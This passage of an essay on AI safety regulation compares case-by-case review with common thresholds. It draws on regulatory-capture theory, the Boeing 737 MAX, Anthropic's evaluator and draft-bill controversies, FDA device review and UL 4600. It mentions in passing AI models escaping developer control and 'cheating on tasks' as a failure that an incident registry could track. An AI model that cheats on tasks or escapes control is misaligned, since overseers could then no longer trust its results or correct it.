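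Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw that, if reported, would cost developer B $100 million in delayed sales. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so assume B has to spend $4 to give the reviewer something worth $1. B can then offer favours worth up to $25 million to the reviewer, and the government would have to offer a reward of the same value to keep the reviewer honest. If the flaw delayed only one feature and cost B $4 million, a $1 million reward would be enough.

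Laffont and Tirole also show when uniform treatment is worthwhile. In a second model, a firm serves two groups of customers and knows which is cheaper to serve. The group that costs more to serve may pay the firm to lie about the costs so that it gets a lower price. If the cost difference is small, the government does best to set one price for both groups, which removes the reason to lie and wastes little. If the difference is large, separate prices are better. By analogy, a common threshold is most attractive when developers' systems are similar.

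But a threshold can also make a small difference in a measurement very valuable to a company. If B's safeguards must last 200 hours and the testers measure 195, raising the result by five hours is worth $100 million to B, which gives B a strong reason to influence whoever reports the measurement. A reviewer weighing several kinds of evidence might hardly care about five hours. The regulator could weaken B's incentive by allowing wider release as safeguards improve, instead of setting a single pass mark.

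### How much evidence a finding of capture needs

People often allege capture after a regulator fails, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. An accuser should first give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also have evidence that the industry deliberately sought this shift and caused an appreciable part of it.

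Stigler's truck statistics fall short of this standard because they show that the limits suited the railways, but not that the railways caused them. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American case, but they find gaps in the proof even there. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". The definition would exclude reviewers who drift towards a developer's point of view unless the developer intended this. That drift matters to someone designing a safety regime even if nobody intended it.

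Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They suspect strong capture is far less common. A reviewer who is too friendly to B may therefore still be better than no reviewer.

### How case-by-case reviewers lose their independence

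A case-by-case reviewer depends on the developer for evidence and will need its cooperation again on its next model. The reviewer therefore has a reason not to press too hard for documents the developer would prefer to keep private.

Repeated contact strengthens this dependence. After several reviews, the reviewer knows B's staff and their problems well, but has probably never met anyone B's model might harm. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal commission that supervised railways. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction.

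The reviewer may also want to work for B one day. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. B doesn't have to promise anything. In the model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), a firm may even prefer offering future jobs to paying secret bribes, because other regulators can see it rewarding their lenient colleagues.

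If a developer chooses and pays its reviewer, a strict reviewer may lose the next contract, even if the fee for this one doesn't depend on the verdict. Medical device regulators already rely on user fees and private certifiers. Capture is harder to detect when the reviewer doesn't publish its reasons, because rivals and the public can't tell whether it accepted a weak safety case out of leniency or made a sound judgement based on confidential evidence.

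### How companies can capture a threshold

Companies can capture a threshold when the regulator sets it. Suppose the regulator is considering a minimum of 200 hours, and B's safeguards last 250 hours while C's last 120. C will lobby for a minimum of 100. B may lobby for 240, which would shut C out of the market. Industry influence can therefore make a threshold too strict as well as too weak. The regulator also has to ask developers what is technically possible, so it depends on their information here too.

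A limit can also favour the products established companies already sell. If a regulator made FAR.AI's list of existing defences compulsory, for example, a new company that protected its model differently might fail the requirement, even if its method worked better.

Smaller developers may struggle with the cost of compliance. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large companies cope much better with the cost of US drug approval, and that costly rules after the financial crisis drove many small banks out of business. A $20 million set of tests would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. This uneven burden doesn't prove capture, since almost any rule has winners and losers. Preparing a safety case is expensive for small companies too,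 and politics sometimes favours them. According to Stigler, the US oil import quotas of 1959 allowed the smallest refineries to import 11.4% of their daily oil input, but the largest only 3.8%.

Companies may also benefit when a regulator is slow to revise a rule. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that the cost was now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the limit survived. AI developers can benefit from delay even without lobbying for it, because a test that was demanding two years ago may now be easy to pass.

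Thresholds give companies fewer opportunities for capture, but each success has a larger effect. Suppose ten models need approval, and a developer has a 10% chance of capturing each review, independently of the others. There is then a 65% chance that at least one review is captured (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If companies also have a 10% chance of capturing a common threshold, the expected number of affected models is one under either approach, but the threshold has a 90% chance of affecting no models and a 10% chance of affecting all ten. If a single unsafe release could cause a catastrophe, the threshold is the better choice unless companies' chance of capturing it rises above 65%.

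Companies would probably be more likely to capture a common threshold than a single review, because they have more to gain from changing a rule that covers ten models. But they would have to lobby more openly if the regulator published its proposals and let critics respond. A common threshold seems harder to capture quietly, provided that someone independent of the developers measures the results.

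### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without that independence. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had detailed rules for all manufacturers, including a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. But it delegated much of the compliance checking to Boeing's own employees.

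The rules were also stricter for more dangerous failures. Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the strictest limit did not apply. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request.

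An accident doesn't prove capture, but when an agency's managers side with the company against their own experts, that is closer to the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss want. AI regulators could make the same mistake with a 200-hour threshold if they let B's employees run the test and decide which attacks count.

### Evaluators inside the company

Frontier developers are considering a closer relationship with their reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access. They will check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams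 and can publish without its editorial control. This should make them less dependent on the evidence the company chooses to show them, but it also increases their contact with its staff.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also warns that evaluators will depend on Anthropic's backers if the backers pay them, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn for similar work will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

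Amodei partly answers the first objection by asking governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. METR, Amodei's example of a possible evaluator, also has a better record than the comparison with Enron implies. It took no payment for its autumn assessment and publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. But the evaluators will need firmer rights than METR had during that assessment, when Anthropic could refuse requests and redact the results.

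Karpf is right that a voluntary arrangement is fragile, but legal backing doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

Four days after Nolan's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", would set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a national minimum that states could exceed. Such a law would stop developers from writing their own limits, but companies could still lobby the government while it wrote the standards. The proposal also leaves open whether those standards should be common thresholds or requirements for case-by-case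 review.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

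Outside evaluators would check each developer's models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. C could then hire one reviewer with a reputation for leniency and would not need to submit its safety case to several.

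The draft would also have made the rules slow to revise. It would have overridden some state AI laws without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened them. Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson at first said the draft contained "sensible policies". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces a longer, later defence by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill. He said the harm thresholds came from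 California law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He also said that courts should guard against abuse of the power to block models, but that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government could never use it. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and make clear that states could still help set standards for evaluators.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied, partly because the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer had chosen. That seems to be the most serious weakness, because even a much lower harm threshold would help little if the government learned about the danger too late.

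The draft is evidence of lobbying but not yet of capture, because Congress has not adopted it. Critics found its weaknesses within days of reading it, which supports the idea that a written rule is easier to challenge than a private verdict, although the critics could read this draft only because someone leaked it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Publishing a reviewer's reasons makes leniency easier to spot. METR's work shows that reviewers can publicly disagree with a developer in useful detail, but individual examples aren't enough to tell how much publication changes reviewers' behaviour. Developers have legitimate secrets, so reviewers should at least list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out, as METR did.

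There is evidence that the prospect of a future job can influence reviewers, but less evidence about the best remedy. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Job prospects can also make reviewers stricter, if companies want to hire people who have shown skill in difficult cases. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that banning all later employment is usually less efficient than allowing it depending on what the regulator reported, but this result comes from a model. A ban could also deter skilled reviewers, who are already scarce in AI.

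Pooled funding and assigned reviewers have the strongest evidence, from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

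All the factories faced the same pollution limits, so the limits alone had not kept the auditors honest. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most or whether regulators should also rotate reviewers. Rotation would limit repeated contact, but each new reviewer would have to learn about the company from scratch. AI regulators would also find a judgement about a safety case harder to recheck than a pollution reading, though they could repeat a random sample of the tests behind the judgement.

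## What does medical device review show?

Medical device regulators have combined case-by-case review with uniform thresholds for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under a 1976 law that sorts devices into three classes by risk, from class I (such as tongue depressors) to class III (such as implantable pacemakers). Most class I devices need no review. Some makers have to prove that their device is safe, while others only have to match an earlier product or pass tests that the FDA has chosen.

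### What the FDA fixes and what makers argue

| | Same for every maker | Argued by each maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Premarket approval** | The legal standard, a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | A full case for one device, with clinical evidence |
| **510(k) clearance** | The kind of comparison, with a device already on the market | Which earlier device to use, and why any differences don't make the new one less safe or effective |
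| **De Novo classification** | "Special controls", such as required tests and warnings, for all later devices of the same type | For the first device, that these controls are enough to manage its risks |
| **Recognised standards** | Test methods, and sometimes pass marks | That the standard covers the device's hazards |
| **Safety and Performance Based Pathway** | Performance criteria chosen by the FDA | That the device belongs to an eligible type and resembles an earlier one |

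Premarket approval is the closest to case-by-case review, but it is rare. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, counted about 31 devices a year that took this route between 2008 and 2017, compared with about 2,825 through 510(k). The evidence for approved devices varies in quality. Dubin and colleagues cite research on heart devices in which only 27% of the supporting studies were randomized.

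The 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, requires a new device to have "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, called a predicate. Every maker follows this rule, but the limit it sets depends on the predicate, so a maker that picks a weak predicate has less to prove than one that picks a strong one.

De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the first maker's request, later makers can use that device as a predicate, but they must meet the special controls the FDA sets. This lets the FDA study a real product in detail before it writes the rule, but it also means the first maker can influence the rule its competitors must follow.

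Makers can use recognised standards to support an application by any of these routes. The FDA also has an "abbreviated" 510(k) for devices covered by its guidance, special controls or a recognised standard. Abbreviated 510(k)s made up only 3.0% of the clearances from 1996 to 2009 analysed in Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*.

In 2019 the FDA expanded the abbreviated route into something closer to a common threshold. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, told 24x7 that the maker of a plate for stabilising the spine, for example, could show that the plate meets the FDA's criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* lists ten types of device with published criteria, including sutures, urinary catheters and daily-wear contact lenses. Makers still have to name a predicate. If their device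 misses one of the criteria, they can use the ordinary 510(k), so the pathway simplifies clearance without setting a minimum for everyone.

### Safety cases for infusion pumps

The FDA's main experiment with safety cases concerned infusion pumps, which feed drugs, nutrients and other fluids into patients at a controlled rate. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. Companies carried out 87 recalls, of which 14 were class I, the most serious kind (although class I devices are the least risky kind). In one case, a software fault called a "key bounce" sometimes registered a single keystroke as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100.

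The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA traced many of them to poor design and engineering. The agency had mostly responded to failures one at a time, and it concluded that this wasn't working. In April 2010 it published draft guidance asking manufacturers to include an assurance case, its term for a safety case, in their 510(k) submissions.

By August, the FDA considered the first assurance cases for infusion pumps not particularly successful, according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Richard Chapman, who led the branch that reviewed the pumps, later said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions. Industry speakers at an FDA workshop had worried that stricter requirements could delay safer pumps, though they thought the requirements might also reduce recalls, as The Gray Sheet's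 *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* reported.

The FDA tested safety cases on 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, makers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but they withdrew fewer submissions and the FDA cleared more pumps. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results suggest safety cases helped makers get through review, but more clearances don't necessarily mean safer pumps. The FDA's summary gives no figures for the changes, and the agency was then also offering makers early meetings and software checks, which could have had the same effect.

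Makers and the FDA disagreed widely about how long a safety assurance case would take to prepare. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) estimated 112 hours, or two hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. One commenter said an experienced team needed about ten hours per hazard. Another had informally surveyed pump makers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months.

| Estimate | Hours | Cost at the FDA's rate of $65 an hour |
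|---|---|---|
| FDA | 112 | $7,280 |
| Experienced team, according to a commenter | 560 | $36,400 |
| Average in the industry survey | about 2,050 | about $133,000 |

*The last row assumes 160 working hours in a month.*

The gap exists partly because the two sides counted different things. The FDA left out work that other rules already required, such as finding and controlling hazards. A maker that had done this work well could write up the argument fairly cheaply. One that hadn't would have to do it now, and might attribute the cost to the safety case.

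The FDA's final guidance, published in December 2014, specifies part of the argument. Every maker should show that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivery errors, the wrong medication, contamination and physical injury. The guidance gives examples of possible causes, from air in the tubing to children tampering with the pump, and asks makers to look for others. It also tells makers to argue separately that their list of hazards is complete and to justify the limits they chose for each safety control. It does not prescribe a format for the argument.

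FDA reviewers use data from pumps already on sale to check whether makers' arguments are sound. For example, a maker may claim that nurses will notice an alarm when injury reports show that they often don't.

Even a well-argued safety case can support too weak a claim. The FDA asks for the case as evidence that a pump is as safe and effective as its predicate, so a pump could meet that test and still share its predicate's weaknesses. The cases are also confidential, and the FDA did not plan to publish or tabulate the results, so outsiders can't compare two makers' cases or see whether the quality improved.

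Recall data don't clearly show whether infusion pumps became safer. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* found that the most serious recalls peaked in 2013 and then gradually declined until 2017. But *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* reports that pumps were still involved in 10 of 32 device recalls in 2020. Many of the pumps in use had reached hospitals before the new guidance. The FDA had also begun inspecting every registered pump maker in November 2011, which may have uncovered old faults and initially increased recalls.

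### Which route leads to more recalls?

Early evidence seemed to count heavily against 510(k). *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the others were exempt from review.

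But 510(k) covered 98.9% of new devices in Dubin and colleagues' later data. If its share was similar in the earlier period, 510(k) devices made up a smaller share of serious recalls than of new devices.

Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, and allowed for how long each had been on sale.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
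| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

At any given time, approved devices were about 2.7 times as likely as cleared ones to have their first recall (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.4). The FDA sends its riskiest devices through premarket approval and watches them more closely afterwards, so we would expect more recalls among them even if the review worked well. The difference therefore doesn't show that premarket approval makes devices less safe. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had taken different routes.

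Recalls are an imperfect measure because a company may recall a product over a very small chance of harm, and a regulator that looks harder will find more problems.

Even full review misses many problems. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, examined 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 35.2% of them had a serious recall by July 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the recalls had causes that predated approval, most often the design. The typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

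Better studies might help. The most serious recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, but 6.3% of those whose study had a comparison group treated at the same time. Only 20 devices had such a recall, though, and most other features of the devices and their evidence did not predict recalls. A reviewer who reads the whole case may still be unable to detect a fault that takes years to appear.

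### How small differences add up

The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, shows how equivalence can go wrong. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces it back through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons had to replace it unusually often. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed a revision operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements as a whole. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

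Researchers call this kind of gradual change predicate creep. Suppose an implant has a five-year revision rate of 3%, and each new model raises the rate by 15% of its previous value (these numbers are invented). The second model's rate is 3.45%. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. No maker would run such a trial, so the second model would look equivalent to the first, the third to the second, and so on. After ten steps the rate is about 12% (3 × 1.15¹⁰). A trial comparing the last model directly with the first would need only about 130 patients in each group to detect the difference.

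A fixed limit of, say, 5% would have stopped this drift at the fourth new model. A fixed reference device would also have helped, because reviewers could have seen the differences add up. The registries caught the ASR XL partly because they measured every implant the same way.

Later studies support the concern about weak predicates. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices cleared using a predicate with a serious recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a serious recall themselves. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) analysed 35,176 devices, of which makers recalled 11.4%. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of recall. Neither study proves that the choice of predicate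 caused the recalls, since similar devices often share a design or a manufacturer.

Only 0.8% of the devices in Everhart's sample cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls, and 93.9% cited none with an ongoing recall. Devices relying on older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. A long chain of comparisons therefore doesn't always lead to a bad product, but the FDA can't rely on one to show that a product is safe.

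In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, whether 510(k) protected patients and encouraged innovation as well as it could. In 2011 the institute's committee recommended that the FDA phase out 510(k). Its main objection was that comparing a new device with one nobody had properly assessed couldn't establish that the new device was safe. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, Shuren replied that the process "should not be eliminated", though the FDA was open to other proposals. The agency kept 510(k). Manufacturers were complaining at the time that the FDA was already too slow.

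The FDA eventually closed this route to metal-on-metal hips. They were class III devices, which Congress had always meant to go through premarket approval. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for completing the move to premarket approval. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the agency published its final order for these hips in February 2016, so the temporary exception lasted for 40 years after the original law.

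### Who reviews the device, and who pays

Nobody seems to have tested the FDA's consistency by giving the same submission to several reviewers. The nearest evidence compares recalls across offices and specialties. In Maisel's data, the office for diagnostic tests had cleared 32.1% of the recalled 510(k) submissions and 23.0% of those without a recall. Dubin and colleagues found that makers recalled 16.1% of radiology devices and 2.6% of physical medicine devices. The offices may have different standards, but they also review different products, so these figures can't show that one is more lenient.

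The FDA lets accredited outside companies review some lower-risk devices, and the manufacturer pays the reviewer. Maisel found that these reviewers had handled 9.9% of the recalled submissions and 7.3% of the others, which implies a recall rate about a third higher for submissions reviewed outside the FDA. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of device, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

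Companies also pay the FDA itself. Since 2002 US law has required fees for device reviews, and the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry when Congress renews the fees. Depending on this money might lead the FDA to put speed first. But it doesn't lose customers by being strict, because a company owes the fee whatever the decision and can't take its application to a rival agency.

Dubin and colleagues cite one study that found no significant increase in recalls associated with the fee laws between 2007 and 2016. This is some evidence against the worry, but it isn't strong, because fees can also pay for factory inspections, which uncover more faults. If the fees had made reviews slightly worse and inspections slightly better, recalls would not clearly show either effect.

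Europe's system gives manufacturers more influence over their reviewers. A maker of a medium- or high-risk device chooses and pays a private certifier, called a notified body, and the certifiers compete for business. One certificate gives access to the whole EU market. Governments authorise and supervise the certifiers, but for a long time some governments were much stricter than others.

The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants before French regulators stopped the sales in 2010. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, announced its inspections of the company's quality system in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the old law did not generally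 require certifiers to make surprise inspections or test the devices themselves, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

The PIP case involved fraud, so it is better evidence about checking facts than about leniency. A stricter limit on silicone quality would not have helped if nobody tested the silicone. In 2012, the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* investigated leniency more directly. Their reporters posed as a manufacturer seeking approval for a fictitious metal-on-metal hip that resembled implants that had already failed, and they found certifiers willing to approve it. The investigation could not show how common such certifiers were, but a manufacturer that can choose its certifier needs to find only one that will approve its device.

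A new EU regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, has national authorities and the European Commission assess certifiers jointly, and sends the evidence for some high-risk implants to outside experts. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The stricter system also had too few reviewers, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Governments that make AI reviews compulsory could face the same shortage.

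### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that approves a product must also decide how to handle later changes to it. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that, for devices with premarket approval, each additional modification a year, on average, was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of those modifications may have been attempts to fix devices that already had problems. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the original approval as permanent.

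This is harder with AI software because its makers often want to retrain it. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. A maker that follows its approved plan can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

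Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on chest scans, and wants to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the company could release a version that finds 94% and meets the other conditions, but not one that finds 90%. A change that made the software recommend treatment would fall outside the plan and need separate review.

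The plan has the same structure for everyone, but each maker argues for its own changes and limits. Once the FDA accepts them, they work like fixed thresholds for that product. To guard against drift, the law also requires makers to compare new devices with the predicate version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under such a plan.

A plan depends on good evidence for the first version. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that recalls of AI-enabled devices were uncommon, but tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. The paper suggested clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case also has an expiry condition.

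### What carries over to frontier AI

Drift could happen faster in AI than in medical devices, because frontier developers release new models every few months and ten small steps could take a few years instead of decades. Some developers' biological thresholds use fixed baselines, which guard against this, but a regulator that accepts similarity to an approved model as evidence of safety could still miss a large overall change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a provision for models similar to safe ones. Regulators could limit drift by requiring comparisons with a fixed earlier model as well as the newest one.

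The infusion pump guidance is harder to adapt to frontier models. A pump has a narrow intended use, which is why the FDA could name four hazards that every maker should address. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and help plan experiments, and users may find dangerous uses that its developer never considered. A regulator could still set a short list of known hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and require each developer to search for others. But it would be much harder to argue that the list is complete than it is for a pump.

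Medical regulators can also learn from outcomes in ways that AI regulators often can't. The joint registries could count repeat operations and compare implants within a few years, but AI regulators can't wait for several catastrophes to find out which safety cases were wrong. A clean record wouldn't prove much either. If 50 models were on sale for two years (100 model-years) without a catastrophe, statisticians' "rule of three" would put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each model's risk at about 3% a year (3 ÷ 100). That is 300,000 times the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. For common failures such as cheating on tasks, though, an incident registry could work much as it does for hip implants.

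The FDA's common criteria also depend on having many similar, well-understood products. The agency has thousands of clearances to learn from each year, but has published criteria for only ten types of device under its newest pathway. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and nobody understands their models as well as engineers understand a bone screw. Common criteria may work better for parts of an AI system. For example, several developers use classifiers to block questions about weapons, and a regulator could require each classifier to stop a set number of known attacks. Each developer would still have to argue that the classifier, the model and its other safeguards were safe together.

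## What does the self-driving vehicle standard UL 4600 show?

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, takes the idea behind the FDA's list of infusion pump hazards much further. It gives companies hundreds of pages of things to consider when they write a safety case, but it sets no pass mark.

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit that writes safety standards, published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The idea came up soon after a prototype Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was the main technical contributor. "We're not standardizing the product," he said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." Companies can use any sensors and software, and the standard is voluntary.

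The second edition, from March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, assessment, sensors and object tracking, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). That edition also required vehicles to let occupants get out safely on demand. The third edition, from March 2023, added examples for self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The publisher had expected to update the standard about once a year but had not issued a fourth edition by June 2026.

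### Prompts and omissions

The core of UL 4600 is a list of numbered clauses, each followed by more detailed "prompts". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the grades of prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended, with a separate category for pitfalls. The topics range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre marks on a newly paved black road. Koopman calls them "Did you think of that?" items and says companies only have to deal with those that matter for their vehicle.

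A company can exclude a difficult condition from its operational design domain, the set of circumstances in which the vehicle is meant to drive, but UL (2023) requires it to argue that the exclusion is safe.

UL uses snow as an example. If a company decides that its cars won't drive in snow, its safety case still has to cover unforecast snow that starts during a trip. The company might argue that the car can stop in its lane. Since a stopped car is also a hazard, the company would need evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. A reviewer can then check the weather records, or ask what happens if 50 cars stop at once.

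UL 4600 does not cover how much risk society should accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that under the standard, a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk meets the safety case's own definition of acceptable. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has a lot of freedom. One company could aim for no more than one death per 100 million miles and another for no more than one per 500 million, and both could conform.

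### From a prompt to a warning on the road

UL 4600 also requires companies to keep testing their argument after the vehicles are on the road. They do this with safety performance indicators, each of which sets a threshold for a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false.

In the 2019 draft of the standard, for example, one clause covers the claim that the car's perception, its ability to detect what is around it, works acceptably well. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the company must support this claim with at least two figures, the rate at which the car misses real objects and the rate at which it detects objects that aren't there. False detections matter too because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

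Suppose a company claims that its cars detect pedestrians early enough to avoid hitting them. In tests, to use invented numbers, the cars miss 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at a distance of 50 metres. The company's indicator is the rate of late detections on the road. Whenever a car comes within 10 metres of a pedestrian, it checks whether it had already detected that person at 50 metres. The threshold is 2 late detections per 10,000 pedestrians. In the first month the cars pass 500,000 pedestrians and detect 140 of them late, which is 2.8 per 10,000. This is above the threshold, so the claim has failed even though nobody has been hurt. The company finds that most of the late detections happened at dusk, and stops running the cars at dusk until it has retrained the software.

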